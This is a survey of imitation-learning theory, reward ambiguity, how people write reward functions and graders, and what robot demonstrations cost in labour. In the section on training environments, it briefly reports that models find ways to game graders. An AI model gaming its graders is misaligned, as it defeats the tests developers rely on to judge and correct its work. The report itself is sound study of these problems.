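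The result also applies to DAgger, since it holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice as it goes along. In a situation it has never seen, the learner doesn't know what the demonstrator would do or where any action leads, and a wrong guess may be impossible to undo.

Knowing how actions change the situation, for example from an accurate simulator, does help. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the demonstrator wherever one half of the recordings shows what to do. Elsewhere, it uses the simulator to choose actions so that situations and actions occur about as often as in the other half. This reduces the worst-case shortfall by a factor of at least √H, ignoring constants, or 10 for a task of 100 steps.

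Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by improving the second step of the argument for εH². That step adds up H separate chances of a mistake, but they directly bound the chance of any mistake in the whole run.

If a candidate policy would disagree with the demonstrator at some point on 10% of runs, each demonstration has a 10% chance of ruling it out, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The chance that it fits all 100 of 100 demonstrations is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A longer task gives the policy more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also includes more steps that can reveal a mistake.

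With a finite set of candidate policies, the chance that the chosen one makes a mistake during a run is at most proportional to

log(number of candidates) / number of demonstrations.

The formula doesn't include the horizon. Multiplying the formula's value by the largest possible total reward gives a bound on how far the robot's return falls short.

The proof applies to behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is log(1/p) when the policy gave probability p to the action the demonstrator took. The sum of these losses over a trajectory measures how improbable the whole recorded sequence of actions is under the policy. Developers already train language models this way.

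The difference from the earlier result lies in the number of candidates. If the demonstrator may follow a separate rule at every step, a task of 200 steps has twice as many rules to learn as one of 100, and the logarithm doubles. Nearly all practical systems use the same network at every step, which avoids this growth unless the longer task also needs a more complicated policy. This table shows how many more demonstrations are enough to keep the same guarantee when the horizon doubles:

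| | Maximum total reward stays the same | Maximum total reward doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule at every step | No more | Twice as many |
| Separate rule for each step | Twice as many | Four times as many |

These figures assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. This is a serious limitation, because people vary. Foster and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator varies, learning even a policy with one rule for all steps can take four times as many demonstrations if the maximum total reward doubles.

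The candidates must also include the demonstrator's exact policy. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the learner the same neural network design as the demonstrator. Nobody can do that for a human demonstrator, and Bagnell considers this kind of assumption generally far too strict. If even the best candidate has some error rate at each step, the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's can again grow with H².

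For policies that use the same rule at every step, they find that asking for corrections can't guarantee a better dependence on the horizon for every set of candidate policies. Corrections can still help in other ways. In one two-step example, the demonstrator's first action is very hard to predict, but the second action can easily correct a mistake in the first. Behaviour cloning has to learn the difficult first action, while DAgger needs to learn only the correction.

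### When actions are continuous

Both sets of results count each action as either right or wrong. This works for chess moves or words, but motor commands are real numbers. If the demonstrator sends 0.4136 and the robot sends 0.4137, the robot's action is wrong by this standard.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can predict certain continuous functions to within about 1/n from n examples and still have no chance of matching them exactly. A robot with continuous controls is therefore almost certain to make a "mistake" on every run, so a bound based on the chance of a mistake is useless. The robot's performance depends instead on whether its small errors grow during the run.

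Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon H even when the machine is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. In the tasks they construct, the machine is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it, and the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic. Yet for any learner that produces a similarly smooth policy, there is a task on which the final error is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the lowest error achievable in the situations the demonstrator encounters, until it reaches a ceiling. For a horizon of 100, 1.05^H is about 130.

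The proof uses two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. Putting numbers into their construction gives the following pair. The state of each machine consists of two numbers, p and q, and the policy chooses two commands, u and v:

| | Next value of p | Next value of q |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1.5p + 0.75q + u | −0.75p + v |
| Machine 2 | −0.875p + 0.75q + u | v |

If u and v are always 0, both machines eventually settle at p = q = 0. In machine 1, a positive p makes q negative, which pushes p back down.

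Every demonstration starts with p = 0. On both machines, the demonstrator sets u to −0.75q and v to 0, which brings the machine to rest in one step. The recordings are identical, and none of them shows what the demonstrator would do if p were not 0.

Suppose a small error makes p equal to 0.001. A smooth policy responds to small values of p roughly in proportion, so u is about ap − 0.75q for some number a. Each step then multiplies p by 1.5 + a on machine 1 and by a − 0.875 on machine 2. Setting a to −1.5 removes the error in one step on machine 1, but multiplies its size by 2.375 at every step on machine 2. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which still multiplies the error's size by 1.1875 per step on both machines, so an error of 0.001 grows to almost 1 after 40 steps.

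Doing nothing would have been safe, but copying the demonstrator cancels the effect of q on p that kept machine 1 stable. In the full proof, the first small error comes from another part of the task, where the demonstrator's policy follows a curve that no finite number of demonstrations can determine exactly.

The result holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, even if it applies inverse reinforcement learning without further practice on the machine. A learner that knew how the machine worked could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the machine stable. In a simulation of the construction, random commands did better than every learned policy. Behaviour cloning did worse as training went on, even though its prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell.

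### Policies and data that avoid the problem

The policies that fail are smooth, use no memory and add at most the same kind of randomness in every situation. Dropping any one of these restrictions can allow a policy to handle both machines. A policy could set a to −1.5 on odd steps and 0.875 on even steps, which removes the error within two steps on either machine. It could also choose between the two values at random, which soon removes the error on most runs but lets it become very large on a few. A policy with memory could use changes in p to identify which machine it is controlling. A policy that isn't smooth could switch between the two responses according to the size of the error.

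Another solution is to collect more varied demonstrations. If they include a good spread of values for p, they show the right response to an error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to the horizon if the data is sufficiently spread out and the demonstrator is smooth and keeps the machine stable.

The problem is worse if the machine isn't stable on its own, like a broom balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in this case, every learner has a task on which its error grows at least in proportion to 2^H, up to a ceiling. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 in ten steps. Randomness, memory and abrupt changes in the policy don't prevent this growth. Alternating worked on the two machines because there were only two responses to try. This proof uses machines whose state has many dimensions, so a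 policy can't try enough responses before the error becomes large.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a remedy for each case. Robotics engineers already use both remedies.

For stable machines, the remedy is action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before the next observation. On a stable machine, the danger comes from the policy's reactions to its own errors. The robot doesn't react during a chunk, so the errors have time to die away. This works even though control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback.

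Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunks are long enough, a policy's total error is at most a constant multiple of its error in the situations the demonstrator encountered, however long the task is. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the robot must carry out each one in full. Predicting eight actions and taking only the first before predicting again doesn't give the same protection. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable on some imagined version of the machine, which need not resemble the real one. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly enforce this stability.

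Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there. Chunking greatly improved success on a simulated tool-hanging task that used such a controller, but made performance much worse for a simulated running robot that didn't.

For unstable machines, the remedy is to add random noise to each of the demonstrator's commands before carrying it out, but record the command the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how to recover from small errors. A policy's own errors also reach the machine through its commands, so the noise pushes the machine in the same directions those errors would, and most strongly in the directions where errors grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the policy's total squared error is at most proportional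 to the horizon times its squared error on the recordings.

The clean half of the demonstrations matters because noise can shift the machine's average path. If all the demonstrations are noisy, some error can remain even when the policy fits them well.

Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection and never puts a half-trained policy in control. It did about as well as DAgger in simulated running tasks, but the demonstrators there were trained neural networks. A person may find it much harder to work with an arm that keeps jerking. The proof assumes that the machine responds smoothly, which is doubtful when a gripper first touches a cup. Zhang and colleagues also warn that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous robots.

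### Which tasks are risky

According to these results, the riskiest tasks are long, use continuous controls and make mistakes impossible to correct, and their demonstrations all follow similar paths. These features matter most in combination. A long task may be safe if every mistake is easy to correct, while an unstable machine can fail within a few steps.

The number of steps can also be misleading. Bagnell suggests treating the horizon as how long a mistake can do damage. Clearing ten cups may take 1,800 steps, but if a badly placed cup has no effect on the next one, the horizon is closer to 180 steps.

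The theorems don't show how often real tasks behave like the worst cases. A lower bound of this kind shows only that each learner does badly on at least one task. Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon on four simulated tasks. A walking figure with six continuous controls did no worse on longer runs when they scaled the rewards so that longer runs didn't count for more. Results were slightly better on longer runs of an Atari game and slightly worse on longer runs of a car-racing task. Performance clearly fell with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complicated policy.

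The walking result shows that continuous control and a long horizon aren't enough to cause failure. This is consistent with the exponential lower bound, which concerns specially constructed machines. For a real robot, designers seldom know whether the conditions hold, and testing the trained policy is usually easier than finding out. To check the conditions, they would need to know how hard each mistake is to correct, whether the machine is stable, and whether their network can represent what the demonstrator does.

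### Many goals fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations can fit more than one reward, so a robot that copies every recorded action perfectly may still do the wrong thing in a new room. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there are always many. One of them gives 0 for everything, which makes every policy optimal.

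Suppose the sink in one kitchen is by the left-hand wall. In each demonstration, someone lifts a cup from a table in the middle of the room, carries it left and lets go of it in the sink. One possible reward gives 1 for releasing a cup in a sink, and another gives 1 for releasing it by the left-hand wall. With a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrated path has a return of 0.81 under both, and no other path does better. In a second kitchen, the sink is on the right:

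| Action in the second kitchen | Return if the goal is the sink | Return if the goal is the left-hand wall |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the cup left and release it | 0 | 0.81 |
| Carry the cup right and release it | 0.81 | 0 |

A single demonstration in the second kitchen would show whether the goal is the sink or the left-hand wall, but another thousand in the first kitchen wouldn't. Behaviour cloning has the same problem even though it doesn't infer a reward function, because a policy that heads for the sink and one that heads for the left-hand wall predict the recorded actions equally well.

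Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by adding their own preferences. They favoured rewards that were small and mostly zero, and that made the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. These preferences rule out the all-zero reward, but they don't distinguish a reward for the sink from a reward for the wall.

This example assumes that the demonstrator always does what is best for their goal. If they leave a cup behind the kettle, they may want it there or may have overlooked it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a "planner", which is the way a person turns what they want into actions. The same behaviour then has several complete explanations:

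- The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.
- The person wants nothing and acts from habit.
- The person wants the opposite of what the first explanation supposes and always chooses the worst action for getting it.

Watching a person in more settings may not separate their goals from their mistakes, because different combinations of goals and mistakes can predict the same behaviour in every setting. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations can be about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour. Separating goals from mistakes therefore takes an assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour alone. A common one is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. If someone regularly forgets cups behind the kettle, a robot that relies on this assumption may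 conclude that the person wants the cups left there.

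## Surveys and project records of how reward functions are written

Designers seldom know enough about a task to calculate a reward by linear programming. They usually write one by hand, train a machine on it, watch what the machine learns and then change the reward.

### What practitioners report

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 (92%) had used trial and error to design their most recent one. Half had been working on a robotics task. Fifteen had drawn on someone else's reward function, and 15 had shaped their reward.

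Thirteen people revised their reward function because the agent's performance had stopped improving at an unsatisfactory level, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole. So more of them were trying to help the agent learn than to correct which behavior the reward function encouraged. Eighteen judged their reward function by watching the trained agent, which takes a person's time after every revision.

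The sample was small and narrow. Respondents came from the research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, and they took part for a chance to win a $15 gift card. Even if the sample had been random, the true share using trial and error could be anywhere from about 73% to 99%. Respondents also answered from memory and were not asked how many versions they had tried or how long the work took, so "trial and error" could mean adjusting one number or rewriting the reward for months.

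Designers may also have to start over on a reward function when the learner changes. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on a small grid where an agent must eat as often as possible but can't eat while thirsty. They trained the same learning algorithm with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the reward functions by how often the agents ate during training. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With one reward function, agents ate on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

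Most of those rewards were mechanical combinations of four numbers, and no designer would try many of them. But the rankings agreed little better for 107 rewards that experts wrote in a user study. Across four learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These results come from a single small task, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

### Rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did, by rewarding habits such as passing other vehicles, staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team acknowledged that its racing car failed to take the best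 line partly because the reward favoured the centre of the track.

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, starting with a weighted sum and adjusting its weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues cite this as a finding about all 19 papers in the review, but it covers only eight.

Knox and colleagues give four reasons why driving rewards are hard to write. One is that good driving has many attributes, including progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They examined ten of the rewards closely and judged that each left out at least one of these attributes, though they call this exercise highly subjective.

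Even one attribute can be hard to define. If progress means the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the cancellations. The attributes also come in different units, such as fines, minutes and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, as governments already do for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

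The second reason is that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators want different things from how a car drives, and their priorities vary from place to place. A reward that suits one city may need different weights in another.

Third, designers have no established method for judging a reward. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects. Designers usually train a policy and see whether they like it, but bad driving may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward.

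The fourth reason is delayed feedback. A car may arrive half an hour after a particular steering command, so designers are tempted to shape the reward. Eight of the ten closely studied papers clearly used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the outcomes the designers wanted or discussed guarantees like the one for potential-based shaping.

### Calculating the crash risk a reward allows

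Knox and colleagues also propose a check that requires no training, which is to calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward than driving.

They applied it to a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing an intersection. The car gets −0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds, and they leave out discounting. The returns are then:

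| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Car crosses safely | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Car stays still until the 20-second limit | 100 | −1 |
| Car crashes halfway across | 10 | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 |

These returns are in the right order. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test failed even this part of the check, because they gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that never moved.

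The problem with the intersection reward appears when the outcome is uncertain. Let p be the chance of crossing safely. Driving and staying still have the same expected return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores better than waiting as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. At that rate, the car makes about five safe crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels only about 110 metres per collision.

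The collision penalty would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10 for the reward to favour driving only when fewer than one crossing in 10,000 ends in a crash. With a penalty that large, the learner may settle on never moving early in training, because the car still crashes often and staying still earns more reward than driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty to its full value as the driving improves.

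The result also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety. Isele and colleagues set the time limit at 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. With that limit, the penalty for waiting until time runs out is 3 instead of 1. If the other numbers stay the same, driving scores better than waiting even when a third of crossings end in a crash. A reader therefore can't work out what a reward encourages without knowing such details. Only one of the ten closely studied papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run. Knox and colleagues had to get the other nine papers' missing details from the researchers who wrote the papers.

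Even the most cautious of the nine rewards gives a higher score for driving than for not driving when a car crashes 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. These estimates rely on assumed speeds and distances, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but the gap is large enough to remain even if those assumptions are far off. The rewards come from research papers, so they don't show what companies use in cars on public roads.

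### Measuring a reward on a real robot

A driving simulator tracks every vehicle's position, so a program can calculate these rewards with almost no extra work, but on a real robot someone has to provide the measurements.

A dense reward for clearing a table might depend on the distance from the gripper to the nearest cup and from that cup to the sink. The designer could put markers on the cups and track them with cameras. A sparse reward only requires a way to detect that a cup is in the sink, but the detector has to work even when the cup is upside down or hidden behind a pan. If the detector sometimes mistakes a bowl for a cup, the robot may learn to put bowls in the sink.

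After each attempt, someone also has to put the cups back on the table. If this takes 30 seconds, 1,000 attempts require more than eight hours of work, even if the reward is a single line of code. A second robot or a mechanical device could do it, but someone would have to build or program that.

Another option is to have people score recordings of the robot. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used simulations to compare marking whole recordings as successful, which is usually easier, with marking every time step, which is laborious but shows exactly when the robot succeeded. For a task of putting an object in a box, they used 181 marked recordings for the first method and 28 for the second, each with up to 400 steps. They found that the step-by-step labels weren't necessary if there were enough successful recordings.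 But their labels came from the simulator's own reward, so the experiment doesn't show how long people would take to produce them.

### Rewards learned from camera images

Recent systems calculate rewards directly from camera images. *Rewarding DINO*, by Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), takes two images and a written goal and produces a score for how well the robot is doing. They trained it on 24 simulated tasks that already had hand-written rewards. It learned to predict which of two moments in the same task had the higher reward.

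The trained model doesn't need the exact object positions that the original rewards used, which are often available only in simulation. Krack and colleagues found that it also worked in some new settings, including on a real robot. A laboratory could therefore avoid fitting sensors to every object and writing a new dense reward for every similar task.

Someone still had to write the original rewards. The system also needs a clear view of every relevant object, so it uses two cameras. When the true rewards of two moments differed by 6% to 70% of the full range, the system ranked them correctly more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell for larger differences, partly because two images can look alike when only one shows a successful state. For example, the system couldn't identify the exact frame in which an object slipped from the gripper, so a cup that is about to fall may score almost as well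 as one the robot is holding securely.

Most other methods of this kind learn from videos of successful demonstrations and treat later frames as closer to the goal. This avoids hand-written rewards but requires demonstrations. Krack and colleagues point out that the resulting score can favour one way of doing the task and may be unreliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover. A robot learning from scratch spends much of its time in such situations. Some developers create artificial examples of failure by playing successful videos backwards or pairing them with instructions for a different task.

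None of these methods puts the cups back on the table.

### Tests, checkers and rubrics for language models

Resetting is much easier when the agent is a language model working on a computer, because a program can restore the original files. The reward comes from a grader that scores each attempt. For a programming task, the grader may be a test suite, a set of small programs that run the agent's code and check the results. For a mathematics problem, it may be a checker that compares the final answer with the correct one. For a written report, it may be another language model that scores the work against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

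Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software, published from 2018 to 2025. They found that the choice of reward depends largely on whether a program can check the result, and how cheaply:

| Task | Common reward | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program from a description | Passing tests | Few early attempts may pass |
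| Completing unfinished code | Similarity to the original code | Fragments often can't run |
| Fixing a fault in a large project | Passing the project's tests | Running the tests is expensive |
| Finding security flaws | Agreement with labelled examples | Reliable tests are often unavailable |

When tests take a lot of computing time, developers may use a faster substitute. One system for fixing faults in large projects scored each fix by its similarity to a reference fix instead of running the tests. With this method, a correct fix may score badly if it looks different from the reference.

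Software also has goals that can conflict. Code can pass every test and still be insecure, slow or hard to read. Combining these goals in one reward raises the same weighting problem as combining travel time with collisions. Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the main reward wherever they exist, and adding rewards for other qualities only in ways that keep correctness first. For example, one system rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests.

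Many software projects already have test suites written for other purposes. A team that trains an agent on these projects can use the tests for much of the reward instead of writing it themselves. Tasks such as booking a flight or preparing a legal memo have no such tests, so someone has to create the grader.

### What training environments cost

An environment, as developers use the term, is a simulated workplace together with the actions available in it. By around the start of 2026, more than 35 companies had emerged to sell environments, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. Some hire programmers to build copies of shopping or food-delivery websites, where an agent can practise without placing real orders. These copies often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them.

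Before a copied website can provide a reward, someone has to write tasks, such as ordering a vegetarian meal for under $20, and a grader for each one. The website's cost per task may be small if it supports many tasks. For example, a $20,000 website used for 500 tasks costs $40 per task.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed 18 people about these environments and reports that graders need extensive revision because models find ways to game them. It also reports that the hardest parts of producing environments in large numbers are coordinating task writers and checking the quality of their work. A price for the initial version may therefore leave out much of the work.

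The cost of a rubric depends heavily on who writes it. If a doctor charges $150 an hour and needs two hours to write and test a rubric for one medical question, rubrics for 1,000 questions would cost $300,000. These numbers are invented, and prices for expert-written rubrics are harder to find than prices for copied websites.

Computing costs offer another way to judge how much a developer could reasonably spend on a task. Mechanize's 2025 essay *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* forecasts that the cost of computing for training on a single task will reach a few thousand dollars within a year. It assumes a price of $15 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) and about 100,000 tokens per attempt, so each attempt costs $1.50. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task on each of five occasions, the computing costs $480, or $2,400 if attempts become five times as long.

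If a badly written task wastes this much computing, it makes sense to pay more for a good one. But Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. The estimate is also very sensitive to its assumptions. With 100 attempts at ten cents each, the computing costs only $10. The calculation gives a sensible budget for a task, not how much work it takes to write.

Investors evidently expect demand to continue. In July 2026, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments for training and testing agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). The amount reflects what investors think the business could be worth, but it is weak evidence of what a single environment costs.

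### Why the hours are unknown

Almost none of this evidence records how many hours people spend on a reward. A $20,000 website could take 500 hours of work at $40 an hour or 200 hours at $100, and fewer once the seller's other expenses and profit are subtracted from the price. The price also leaves out any work the buyer does afterwards.

Research papers usually present the final reward and leave out the versions that failed. Teams that never find a workable reward may not publish. Roy (2024) writes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research uses established benchmarks, which come with a reward. The researchers behind most of the literature can therefore avoid writing rewards, a task that Roy thinks strongly affects whether real applications succeed.

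Reviews have selection problems too. Masud and colleagues excluded papers that used a simple measure of success without analysing the reward's design. That is reasonable for a review of reward design, but it means their sample can't show how often a simple reward is enough.

Useful records would also separate working time from time spent waiting for training, since the survey's "trial and error" answer covers both. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of a reward in simulation, spending 15 minutes on each and training each one overnight. The search lasts nearly three weeks but takes only five hours of the designer's time. If each version instead needs a day of practice on a real robot, with someone putting the cups back after every attempt, the same search takes 20 working days of human labour.

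## Records of the labour that demonstrations take

Demonstrations leave better records of human work than reward functions do, because someone usually has to be present for each demonstration and every attempt produces a recording of known length. Several papers from 2026 therefore report hours, but they don't all count the same hours.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a person teleoperates a robot to clear ten cups from a table, which takes three minutes. Someone then spends a minute putting the cups back. One attempt in five fails. In an eight-hour shift, setting up the robot and its cameras takes an hour and breaks take another. The remaining six hours are enough for 90 attempts, of which 72 succeed. If someone also spends a minute checking each recording, that adds an hour and a half of work.

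The project then has 3.6 hours of usable recordings, which took 9.5 person-hours (one person working for one hour) to produce. Each three-minute demonstration took about eight person-minutes. This invented example shows how far recorded hours can understate labour. Elapsed time can also mislead, because two people working together for an hour use two person-hours, while one person supervising four robots for an hour uses only one.

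### One project in numbers

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) account for this labour unusually clearly in *Zetta-RSR*. Two operators worked four eight-hour days, or 64 person-hours, including preparation, resets and breaks. They collected 600 accepted demonstrations of five tasks, such as placing a pen in a holder and cleaning a whiteboard, with a total recorded length of 24 hours. On average, each demonstration therefore took 6.4 person-minutes and produced 2.4 minutes of recording. The other four person-minutes went on everything else in the shift, including any failed attempts.

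Their own method starts with 300 of these demonstrations, which they count as 32 person-hours. A policy trained on them then collects more data on four robots, while an AI agent corrects the policy's mistakes and one person supervises. With the better of the two models they tried, six hours of supervision produced 600 more trajectories on the real robots, or 36 seconds of human time per trajectory.

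The paper's abstract describes the saving differently, as six additional hours of human effort producing the equivalent of 48 hours of human data collection. The 48 hours are 1,200 new trajectories, half of them simulated, multiplied by 2.4 recorded minutes each. The appendix makes clear that this figure measures data rather than labour. At the operators' actual pace, demonstrating the 600 real trajectories would have taken 64 person-hours, and all 1,200 would have taken 128.

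### Why the figures differ

Other projects report much less time per demonstration. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, teleoperated robots with human-like hands. Strong, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Sem2Real*, used robot arms with simple grippers to move mugs and drills. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPaint*, timed trained operators until they had 100 successful demonstrations of each of six tasks. This table converts their results into the time for one teleoperated demonstration:

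| Source | Task | Time per demonstration | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Five indoor tasks | 6.4 person-minutes | Two operators' full shifts |
| Lee and colleagues | Picking up and placing objects | 1.6 person-minutes | Two people per session |
| Strong and colleagues | Moving mugs and drills | 48 seconds | Performance and resets, but not set-up |
| Fan and colleagues | Picking up and placing objects | 54 seconds | Elapsed time for 100 successes |
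| Fan and colleagues | Folding clothes | 9.6 minutes | Elapsed time for 100 successes |

Much of the variation in labour comes from differences between tasks. In Fan and colleagues' study, operators took more than ten times as long to demonstrate folding clothes as to demonstrate picking something up and putting it down. Clearing a table took 7.2 minutes per successful demonstration, so 500 would take 60 hours.

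Comparisons of labour also depend on whether it is counted per demonstration or per minute of recording. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one person-hour produced 38 demonstrations, but these lasted only about 22 seconds each, or 14 minutes in total. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, one person-hour produced fewer than ten demonstrations but 22.5 minutes of recordings. Each demonstration in the second study therefore took about four times as much work, although each recorded minute took less.

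Counting set-up time can also change the recorded time per demonstration. Strong and colleagues collected 150 demonstrations in about two hours, excluding 30 minutes spent setting up the robot because every method they compare needs it. Including set-up would raise the time per demonstration from about 48 seconds to a minute.

Lee and colleagues also filmed people doing the tasks with their own hands. One person-hour of filming produced about 45 recorded minutes and 214 demonstrations, 5.6 times as many as teleoperation. Three differences multiply to give this ratio:

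- Filming needs one person instead of two, which doubles the output per person-hour.
- People spend more of each session actually performing the task, which increases the output by a factor of 1.6.
- People finish the task faster with their own hands, which adds a factor of about 1.75.

The gap would therefore be only half as large in a laboratory where one person could run the teleoperation sessions alone. Fan and colleagues found that the gap also depends on the task. People wearing sensor gloves were 2.6 times as fast as teleoperators at picking and placing, but 5.3 times as fast at folding clothes.

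### The largest collections

Google's RT-1 project, a common example, used 13 robots to collect 130,000 trajectories in 17 months, an average of about 7,600 a month. *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (Song, 2025) cites the number of trajectories and the collection time to show how expensive robot data is.

Later projects spread the work across more people and robots. In *DROID* (2024), Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues describe 76,000 demonstrations that 50 people on three continents collected over 12 months. The recordings last 350 hours, an average of seven per collector, so their length is a poor measure of how long people worked. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) presents more than a million trajectories from about 100 robots, totalling nearly 3,000 hours.

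Companies now report far larger totals. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Dyna Robotics titled a 2026 technical report "A 1-million-hour scaling law for world-action models", which Lee and colleagues list among work that learns from human video. At the rates Lee and colleagues measured, recording a million hours by teleoperation would take about 4.3 million person-hours, or more than 2,000 people working full-time for a year. Filming people would take about a third of that labour, and using existing recordings would require no new demonstrations.

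Companies seldom publish how many person-hours these collections took or what they paid for them. Job advertisements give some idea of wages. In 2024, Tesla offered up to $48 an hour to people who would wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets to collect data for its humanoid robot. At $48 an hour, 6.4 person-minutes cost about $5, excluding equipment, management and the robot.

### Sharing control with a planner

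In ordinary teleoperation, a person steers the robot even through easy movements, such as carrying an object across an empty table. *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which planning software handles the easy movements and gives a person control only for difficult steps, such as inserting a part into a hole. While the person controls one robot, the software can move several others and queue them for help.

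Shared control halved the time needed for 200 demonstrations of a three-part assembly task, from 60 minutes to 30. On three other tasks, it saved between 40% and 71% of the time. Fifteen people tried working with and without shared control for ten minutes per task. On a coffee-making task, they averaged 28.7 demonstrations with it and 11.2 without it. They rated the mental demand at 36 on a 100-point scale with shared control and 74 without it. The benefit was smaller for beginners on a harder version of the assembly task, where the four people who had never teleoperated a robot averaged eight demonstrations with shared control and seven without it.

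The timed tasks were simulated, so nobody had to put physical objects back. With a real robot, putting them back would take time under either system, which could reduce the percentage of time saved.

Shared control still records the robot's own actions, unlike most other ways of reducing the labour. But the policy learns only the steps that people demonstrated, so the robot needs the planner when it does the task later. Someone must also describe the task in a formal planning language, supply rough models of the objects and say which steps the planner can't handle, and the collection times don't include this work.

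### Recording people without a robot

A person can also demonstrate a task with a handheld gripper like the robot's. This requires no robot or teleoperation equipment, but the labour still grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The recording contains no motor commands, so software must infer the actions afterwards.

Song proposes giving the gripper a distinctive colour, such as green, and filming it with cameras that measure depth. Software picks out the points of that colour in each frame and fits a 3D model of the gripper to them to find its position and orientation. The position and orientation in the next frame serve as the action for the current one.

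These labels show where the gripper should go, but not how the robot's joints should move or how hard the gripper should press. A person may also reach somewhere the robot can't. Song tested the method only in simulation, with a different robot arm in place of the person, so the results don't show how accurate the labels would be with a real hand and real cameras. Fan and colleagues add that such devices suit simple grippers and can't capture what a hand with several fingers can do.

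Ordinary video needs even less equipment, but it records no grip force and shows a human hand, so copying the finger positions may not give the robot a secure grasp.

Lee and colleagues therefore use a generative model to turn each human video into a video of a robot doing the same thing. A second model, trained on teleoperated robots, estimates the robot's actions from the new video. To check these estimates, they replayed the actions from 66 videos in a simulator, with the objects in their original positions. The robot completed the task 46 times. When they mapped the person's hand movements directly onto the robot, it succeeded 23 times and usually failed because it did not grasp the object securely.

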